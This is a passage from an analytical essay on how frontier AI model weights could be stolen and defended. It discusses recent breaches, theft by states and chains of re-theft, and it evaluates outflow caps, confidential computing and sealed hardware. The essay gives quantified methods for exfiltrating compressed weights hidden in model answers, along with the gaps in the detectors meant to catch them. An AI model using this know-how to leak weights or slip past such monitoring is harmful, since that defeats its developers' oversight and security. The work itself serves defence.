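The closest case since then is the hacking of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, a second attack came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models"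 for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, specifies that the exposed data included the unfinished weights of a few customers' models.

The Fireworks breach probably counts as a theft of weights, though the company has not said how much the intruders copied. They did not steal a frontier model. The weights were unfinished, and because Fireworks serves open-weight models, many of its customers' projects are probably adaptations of files that anyone can download. The intruders may not have been after weights at all. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, connects the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such thieves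 run up more than $100,000 of charges on a victim's account in a day.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by AI agents is another possible case of weight theft. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. So there is still no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

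That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a leak is public by definition, while a thief who means to use a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts all stayed secret. Victims can also be slow to find out what they have lost. When Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had found no sign that the intruders had reached any model data. It reported a month later that they had.

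## Theft by states

A state would probably keep a theft secret, so the best evidence of whether states could steal a model, and would want to, comes from what intelligence agencies have done to other well-defended targets and what they would gain from a model. Even if a state had both the ability and the motive, the result might not be the catastrophe that people who hold the misuse-only view fear.

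### What states have that criminals lack

A criminal group usually buys or finds a zero-day when it needs one. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million, so the most expensive would exceed the budget of an OC3 operation. A state can stockpile zero-days instead. Chinese law requires people who find a flaw to tell the government before they tell the product's maker, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

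Flaws also stay secret for a long time. An earlier RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by anyone else. Suppose a state finds ten useful flaws a year, and outsiders discover half of any batch within five years. If the rate of discovery is steady, the state's stock levels off at

10 × 5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 72 flaws.

Once a state has paid for a stock of attack tools, it can attack one more company for very little. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to break in from scratch.

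States can also reach a target through its suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. The code reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the agency that defends the US government's civilian networks. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to dozens of countries' secrets for decades.

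Recruiting a company's staff as spies is easier than most people imagine, according to RAND, because recruiters can lie about who they are. An engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast might help someone posing as a campaigner for a slowdown, and one who thinks the company is too secretive might help someone posing as a journalist. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Marcus Klingberg passed Israeli research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union while deputy head of the institute that conducted it.

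The Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, combined several of these methods. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. The attackers used at least four zero-days and broke into five of the plant's suppliers. They also reportedly set up front companies to get a mechanic into the building with a USB stick. Other states have also attacked isolated networks. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware built for this purpose over 15 years, and suspected a state in every case. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret American networks find unintended outside communications about 300 times a year, so an attacker who is already inside may only need to wait for one.

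Hackers who break into an AI company must still get 2 terabytes out. Stuxnet damaged machines, and many other famous operations stole passwords, messages or keys, which are tiny by comparison. But the hackers who copied designs for the F-35 reportedly took several terabytes, so a theft on this scale has probably happened before. AI companies may also be easier targets than the Pentagon's contractors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) describes security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3, which is one level below what RAND recommends for defending against a state's ordinary operations.

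### Two recent break-ins

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). Executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public. They did not inform the police or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

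The forum breach is therefore poor evidence about states, though it is better evidence about how a company might misjudge one. States often work through people who look like private hackers, and OpenAI kept the breach to itself, so it had no help from intelligence agencies in identifying this hacker. Some employees worried that China could carry out a similar breach. The hacker saw know-how, which Brundage considers too costly to guard.

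The second case worries the US government. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) recounts a New York Times report of 4 December 2026 that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using AI to break into several American agencies. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. The hackers used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for defending networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Artex directs AI agents through steps that once needed a person, and mostly tries known flaws that the victim has not patched. It has no model of its own and uses outside ones. Its developer withdrew the code in October, too late to stop copies from circulating.

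These breaches may have been less serious than the victims' names suggest. The system that the CIA used was unclassified and analysed public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country consult. Nobody has said publicly how much the hackers took. The hackers also exploited known flaws, so the attack is weak evidence about how vulnerable a laboratory that patches promptly would be.

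Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, told reporters that such tools gain speed but lose stealth and depth. That trade-off is bad for ordinary espionage, because a spy wants to stay in the network for years. A thief of weights might accept it, because 2 terabytes take 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and it doesn't matter much if the victim notices an hour later.

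### What a state would gain

Hacking is currently the strongest military reason to steal a model. A state that had Astra without its safeguards could search for zero-days continuously, without an American company reading its requests. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen presented them as a threat to China and said nothing about acquiring them, but an intelligence service that fears a rival's weapon usually wants to examine it.

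Unreleased models may be even more valuable to states. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing such models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. But an agency that knew of the weaknesses might be able to read or forge communications that others still trust. The companies are withholding their methods and have tightened security around their most capable models.

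A spy who wanted only these weaknesses could steal a few pages of notes instead of the weights. The weights would also offer the chance to find new weaknesses. The known ones will lose value as organisations switch to the newer standards, which both companies plan to do in the first half of 2027. Since two laboratories made such discoveries independently, a state's own researchers might make them too.

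It is less clear whether stealing a model makes economic sense for a state. A state with the engineers and chips to train a model for $200 million would be foolish to spend $1 billion stealing it. But a state that already employs hackers pays much less than that for one more operation, and it may not be able to buy the chips at any price. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in AI and credits American export controls with limiting China's supply. Stolen weights would give China the results of computing it was not allowed to buy, though it would still need chips to run them.

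### Close rivals gain less

A state with strong laboratories of its own gains less from stealing model weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish formidable models as open weights. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put America's lead at six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). That September, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). American agencies attribute some of China's progress to distillation (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

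Chinese hackers already make good use of the AI models available to them. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Other hackers use American services. Martin describes a Chinese-speaking group that found several zero-days in a major security product with Claude, and Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates.

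If the lead over Chinese companies is six to nine months, a year-long OC4 operation to steal the model that is newest when it begins looks pointless, because those companies would match that model before the operation succeeded. An intelligence service would therefore try to gain long-term access and steal each new model as the laboratory finished it. This would be worth far more than stealing one model, because it would remove the lead until someone discovered the intruder.

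North Korea would gain more from a single theft than China would, because it has no comparable laboratories. RAND cites estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so it has the hackers. But it can download Chinese open-weight models for free, and it has few chips to run a stolen model on. For both countries, the gain is how much better the stolen model is than the best one they could get lawfully. Public comparisons may understate that difference, because the leading laboratories delay releasing their strongest models. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, as former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios.

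### What a state might do with the weights

A great power that steals a model and keeps it to itself may gain little for biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on such weapons without any AI, so a state like that hardly needs the help a model gives a novice. It would also have to fear retaliation and the spread of a contagious disease into its own territory. A model that could design a much worse pathogen would matter more, but the state would still have to fear infecting its own population.

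Hacking is more worrying, since states already break into one another's power grids and water systems to prepare for war. A better model could let them do this in more places, and an attack during a crisis could kill many people. A government could also use an obedient model to watch its citizens and to replace officials who might refuse orders. That might make a dictatorship very hard to remove, which counts as a catastrophe even on the misuse-only view. But the regime could probably do much of this with its own country's models, so the theft would cause only part of the harm.

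A state that stole model weights could share them with an ally or a militia. A copy costs nothing and might help the recipient fight a common enemy, but the state would give up control of weights it had worked hard to get. A careful government would let its partners use the model on computers the government controls, as OpenAI does with its customers.

Using contractors makes it harder for a state to keep stolen weights secure. Lee describes a group that developed hacking tools for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, and in 2024 it broke into US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. If contractors like these received copies of a stolen model, private employees would have the weights, and some might sell them.

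### Each new holder is another target

If a careful state steals model weights, the greatest danger may be that it then loses them to others. Intelligence agencies do lose their most secret tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows flaw secret for years so that it could exploit it with an attack called EternalBlue. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack. Within about a month, hackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked 200,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded payment. Russian military hackers then used it in NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. Chinese hackers had also obtained a different NSA exploit, EpMe, and used it for years before anyone found out.

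Few organisations have more money or experience for keeping secrets than the NSA. The exploits it lost were small files, which are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights. But no update can disable a stolen model, whereas Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue before WannaCry.

Nuclear technology also spread through theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company he worked with and used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The spread took decades, partly because each buyer had to build a factory, whereas a buyer of model weights would need only a few dozen AI chips.

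The risk grows with each additional holder of the weights. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 30% chance that a state steals the weights, and that each holder afterwards has a 10% chance of losing them to terrorists or criminals while the model is still dangerous. If these losses are independent, the chance that at least one of n holders loses the weights is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Holders after the state's theft | At least one loses the weights | Including the 30% chance of the first theft |
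|---|---|---|
| The state alone | 10% | 3% |
| The state and three others | 34% | 10% |
| The state and nine others | 65% | 20% |

If terrorists had a 2% chance of stealing the weights directly from the laboratory, the indirect route would still be the larger danger in every row of the table. The table also understates the risk, because a group that stole the weights would become another holder they could be stolen from, and it might publish them for anyone to use.

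The laboratory can do almost nothing about this, since it doesn't choose the state's guards or contractors and may not know that the state has a copy. In the earlier formula, u, the chance that a theft ends in catastrophe, could be high even if the state that stole the weights doesn't want to cause one.

Two things could keep the chain of thefts short. A state that stole the weights to gain an advantage over its rivals might guard them better than the laboratory had, in which case 10% would be too high. The model would also become outdated as it spread. If each theft takes a year, a terrorist group two thefts away may get nothing better than it could download by then. EpMe stayed secret for years in Chinese hands, whereas EternalBlue was in use worldwide within weeks of its publication. A chain of thefts is therefore most dangerous if somebody posts the weights online soon after the first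 theft.

### Which states should security stop?

For people who see AI mainly as a race, the first theft matters more than the chain. The moment Aschenbrenner most feared, when models become able to do AI research, matters because a lead is worth more when research is faster. If the leader is seven months ahead and its model triples the pace of research, the leader can do 21 months of ordinary research before its rival has an equivalent model. A rival that steals the model on the first day removes nearly all of that advantage, if it has enough chips to use the model in the same way.

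In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, China's leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is behind its American rival, OpenBrain, until the Chinese government steals a model called Agent-2. In a later variation, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China is more than six months behind and has spies in every leading American company. It succeeds in stealing a model, though the theft is "not subtle", and DeepCent fine-tunes the model for release under its own name.

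After the theft in AI 2027's original scenario, OpenBrain shuts down many of its data centres' fast connections, so copying the next model would take over three months. This brings the security of its weights to roughly SL4, which still does not guarantee protection from an OC5 operation. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates the protection of weights and research secrets separately. Slower connections do little to protect research secrets.

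The scenario is a carefully worked-out story and cannot show that such a theft is likely. Its worst outcome, human extinction, is also not a case of misuse. In that ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that it suspects of having its own aims, partly because DeepCent is so close behind, and the theft contributes by making the Americans hurry. This ending doesn't support the misuse-only view, though a war between two governments with obedient models would still be very bad.

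Both arguments imply that SL5 is needed before models can automate AI research. A government that expects a theft to decide the race will make it a top-priority operation, which is how RAND defines OC5. If the theft would gain only a few months' progress, the same government may run an ordinary operation, and SL4 would probably be enough.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw a different conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments above all to keep weights and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They expect great powers to deter one another from seeking overwhelming superiority, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power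 spies on the others' projects, and if one seems about to gain such superiority, its rivals sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres.

On this view, a laboratory needs SL3 to stop terrorists and criminal gangs, and SL4 if the rogue actors include a state with hackers as good as North Korea's. SL5 is not essential and might be harmful, because a government that could no longer see into a rival's project might assume the worst and attack it.

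A laboratory could avoid part of that problem by protecting its weights while letting rivals learn roughly how advanced its models are, which doesn't require a copy. Sabotage is harder to separate from theft because a hacker with enough access to corrupt a training run can often read the weights too, although cutting off a data centre's electricity requires no such access.

The larger difficulty for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is that a stolen model can be stolen again. If a laboratory stops at SL4 and a great power steals the model, terrorists can then try to get it from that power, its contractors or its allies. Keeping weights from rogue actors would therefore require either SL5 or confidence that every great power will guard a stolen model well. Great powers share an interest in doing so, because terrorists with a dangerous model would threaten them all, but that interest doesn't guarantee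 success. The NSA had an interest in keeping its EternalBlue exploit secret, and the exploit still leaked in 2017.

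## How weights can be kept from leaving

The main defences take advantage of the size of the weights, the small number of people who need to read them directly, and the specialised chips they run on, whose makers can build in protections.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own computers. If weights are stored centrally, the security team has only a few systems to watch, and a lost laptop matters much less. Researchers lose some convenience because they have to work on shared servers.

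A laboratory can also require two people to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to agree. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still has to fool or control someone else, though that may not be hard if the second person routinely approves colleagues' requests. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests splitting the cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither can unlock the weights alone, even by tampering with the approval software.

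Most staff never need to read the weights. They want to send the model prompts, fine-tune it or measure its activations, and they can do this through a narrow interface. The researcher submits a request, software on the protected machine carries it out, and only the result comes back. If the interface ran any program a researcher sent, someone could send one that copied the weights into its results, so the SL5 draft bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. An experiment that used to take an afternoon might then have to wait for testing and approval. The draft reduces such delays by letting people try out unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. Thiergart warned in the talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

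These measures work well against careless staff, most dishonest insiders and criminals with a stolen password. They work less well against an attacker who has taken over the servers that run the model for customers, because those servers need constant access to the weights and nobody approves each use.

### Capping the outflow

An outflow limit is meant for that situation. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. The time a theft takes is

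T = S ÷ (c × r),

where S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is how much the thief can send out each day without anyone noticing. For the 2-terabyte example model and an outflow of 10 gigabytes a day, T is 200 days. If the thief can compress the weights tenfold, it is 20 days.

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary outflow limits in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. To set them up, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being caught.

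A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount customers need. Ryan Greenblatt was optimistic about this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt argued that the total lifetime output of a company's best model is probably at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, because if customers wanted much more, the company would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. Prompts don't count towards the total because they are incoming data.

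Roy Rinberg's estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) is less comfortable. OpenAI may produce about 1 terabyte of text a day, and a frontier model may be about the same size, so a cap alone would buy one day. A reader of the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes for each data centre. The example model's protection depends heavily on the outflow:

| Outflow available to the thief | Full-size weights | Compressed tenfold |
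|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1 TB a day | 2 days | 5 hours |

A thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would probably notice if every request failed for a day. But in the case at the bottom right of the table, the theft might be over before anyone had worked out what was wrong. The cap also has to cover all the company's sites together. If 20 data centres hold the same model and each can lose 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the full-size model would take 10 days instead of 200.

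Compressing customers' answers makes a tighter cap possible. Greenblatt proposed putting a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the barrier. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. The outer data centre then reconstructs the full text. Rinberg and four co-authors tried this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. A small general model reduced the text to 18% of its size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to 9%.

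They also tested a more radical scheme, in which a weaker model writes the answer itself after asking the strong one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits cross the barrier. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong on its own and the stronger one could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%. Rinberg's post says the scheme fails too often to be ready for use.

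Outflow limits protect only large files. Companies often customise a model by training a small add-on, which may be just 100 megabytes. Rinberg estimates that a business sending out a gigabyte on a normal day could lose such a file in 2.4 hours.

### Compression and hidden data

A patient thief might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled such a theft. Their attacker already controls a server and receives the hidden data through customer accounts. The defender has a fixed chance of catching the attacker each day. Their example is a model the size GPT-4 is thought to be, 1.8 trillion parameters, and they assume that the thief controls at most 0.2% of users and can use a tenth of what those users receive. Their assumptions give these times:

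| What the service sends | Full-size weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

With text only and a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compressing the weights raises the thief's chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, a thief taking the compressed weights would succeed only 15% of the time.

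Compressing stolen weights 32-fold may be realistic, because a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Companies compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to about a fourteenth of its size and retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At a twenty-eighth of its size it scored 48.4%, where guessing would get about 25%.

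A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about a tenth of its size, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The study suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but this estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and the researchers did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Tenfold compression of a frontier model is therefore plausible, and 32-fold is closer to a worst case.

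Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress gained only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, looked promising until they found a way to realign a single layer with little computation, though realigning a whole model seemed much harder. They preferred a watermark that records where and when a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark does not prevent theft, and it is little use against a state that never shows anyone its copy.

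The table supports a cheaper defence that the study also mentions, which is to generate images and voices on separate machines. The servers that hold the main model then need to send out only text. By the study's figures, sending only text instead of text and images makes the theft take about 50 times longer.

A company can also check a model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted computer with the same seed can rerun the request and should get nearly the same answer. A few mismatches are expected because chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic, but many mismatches suggest tampering. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and cut the share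 of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. They estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

Very slow leaks can still go undetected. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a check that can run after every answer without its false alarms piling up, but within 250 answers the check missed some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens. That is nearly three years of output for a company producing a terabyte of text a day, or about 100 days if the weights were compressed tenfold. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief with the key might be able to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

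Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from leaving the building with a hard drive. Greenblatt imagined a data centre with thick concrete walls and one entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. An intruder could also leave the weights where they are and use the model without filters on the company's machines. Redwood Research considers this much less bad than theft, and the company can stop it once it finds out.

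### Confidential computing

Encryption has long protected files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before using it. Confidential computing confines the decrypted data to a protected area of the chip. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
2. When a machine starts, its chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret built in at the factory. This signed statement is an attestation.
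3. A separate system checks that the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, and only then releases the key.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, which the machine's other software and its administrators cannot read.
5. Prompts arrive encrypted, and answers leave encrypted.

This lets a company run its model on machines it doesn't own. If Mistral's early customer had received Miqu in this form, the employee could not have posted a readable copy. Gekker and colleagues also think that, unlike most security measures, this approach would appeal to business customers, who want proof that the AI company and its cloud provider cannot read their data.

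The cloud operator can still see how busy the machines are, how much encrypted data goes in and out, and how much power they draw. Researchers have used such side channels to work out a model's approximate size or its architecture, which is much less information than the weights contain.

Physical access is a bigger weakness. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that current AI chips control who may read their memory but leave the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. Someone with the right equipment and access to the machine might read them directly. According to the SL5 draft, chip makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against people with physical access to the machine, such as a dishonest cloud company or a spy who works there.

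This protection also depends on a lot of other technology. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it relies partly on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The protected area covers at most one rack of machines, and a single unprotected machine in a larger group breaks the guarantee. Attestation proves that the software is the approved version, but that version may still have flaws. Each answer usually takes 10% to 20% longer, and incident responders cannot look inside the protected area when something goes wrong.

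### Sealed modules and scrambled memory

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing this stack of technology with a single device, the *secure weight module*, which would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. The device would accept prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system, which would remove a common target for hackers and might make the design simple enough to prove correct mathematically. If the device detected an attempt to open the case, it would erase its secrets.

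Similar devices already protect cryptographic keys, but a key is tiny and the chips that use it are simple. A weight module needs something close to a full AI accelerator inside the sealed case. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. Ideally, the module would slow the model by less than 10%. Because it would only run finished models, the weights would still need other protection during training.

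A company could use CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, much sooner. AI programs normally store a model's layers in long, orderly blocks of a chip's memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which weights belong where. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters their pieces around the memory and keeps sending meaningless traffic over the connection to the chip. The legitimate program uses a map to find the pieces and runs at normal speed.

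Without CloakLM, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. They could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was in use. But they tried only one method of reassembly, and they concede that attackers may adapt. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, which would still rarely be long enough for anyone to intervene.

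CloakLM also assumes that the software serving the model is trustworthy and that the threat comes from neighbouring machines or physical probes. Outflow limits are designed for nearly the opposite case, in which an attacker may control the server completely, so a company that fears both kinds of attack needs both defences.

### Isolation and public service

The isolated network in the SL5 draft may contain no publicly accessible systems. A chatbot with millions of users is a publicly accessible system.

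The number of copies makes the conflict worse. One copy of the example model fills 25 accelerators, so a service running on 10,000 of them holds 400 copies. Many will be in cloud companies' buildings, beside other customers' machines. Jain and colleagues contrast this with training, which happens in a few closely managed clusters. A company could probably isolate its training much more easily than its service. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep running models at all at SL5.

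The draft avoids the conflict by assuming that a laboratory mainly uses its strongest models itself. It suggests ways to stay within the outflow limit even then, such as discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside carry it out. The public would get the weaker models. This works if those models are not dangerous themselves, but the laboratory gives up the income from selling its best product.

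Isolation has other drawbacks too. Data still has to come in, and some of it may contain text designed to manipulate the models that read it. The draft requires companies to hold and screen all incoming data first, although, according to the draft, nobody can yet screen reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Engineers would ideally work beside the machines, but data centres are often remote, and Thiergart said that none of the engineers want to move to the desert.

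### Which measures do most of the work

Against criminals and insiders, restricting access probably achieves the most for the effort. It uses existing technology and removes easy opportunities for theft, such as a copy on a laptop or an engineer who can download the whole model alone. A state will probably get past some of these controls eventually. Limits on outgoing data matter more then, because they still work after an attacker has taken over the servers, and a simple device can enforce them.

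Experts disagree about how far to rely on limits on outgoing data. The SL5 draft treats a hardware cap as the final barrier if everything else fails, whereas some of RAND's experts expected such limits to fail and to obstruct legitimate work. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply prevent any theft short of physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance that serious effort on limits and compression would at least be a useful layer of defence. Much of this disagreement is about the ratio between how much data a service must send out and the size of its model, which the laboratories know but outsiders can only estimate. The ratio also changes, since larger models make theft slower while voice and video make it faster.

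Confidential computing is useful now against a cloud company's ordinary staff and hackers who get into its systems. It could stop a state with physical access only if chip makers protected the memory itself, and such features take years to design. Companies also lack a common way to check attestations from different makers' chips.

The least developed part is the defense against copying a model through its answers, which every public service has to provide. Even with a perfectly sealed module, a rival could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues suggest revealing less in each answer, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

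## Whether the laboratories can be secured in time

Many of the strongest defences described above are still designs, drafts or experiments. Whether they are ready in time (premise 7) depends on how far the laboratories are from being able to stop an attack by a state, how long the remaining work takes, and how fast attackers improve meanwhile.

### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the story. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below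 SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their security, also puts them below SL3. She told the Financial Times that SL3 is well below what a company needs against a state like China.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair because an outsider cannot see how strictly a company enforces its own rules and could rate its security too high or too low. But it hardly affects whether the company can stop states, since Anthropic doesn't claim to. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days from what its protections cover, and says that no frontier developer can currently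 stop them. The dispute is therefore about whether the two companies are at SL3 or slightly under it.

Their outer defences may be weaker than either rating suggests. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI that September with help from Anthropic's Claude. An attacker who gets into a company still has to reach its weights, which should be behind further barriers. But three people with a commercial model are closer in size to RAND's OC2 than to a crime syndicate.

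AI companies are preparing for spies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November, it told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

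Ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not been published in the same way. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. If that is still true, Google may be ahead of the two companies with published ratings. xAI's 2025 risk framework set a standard of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor, which is roughly what Anthropic promises.

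### What Anthropic promised

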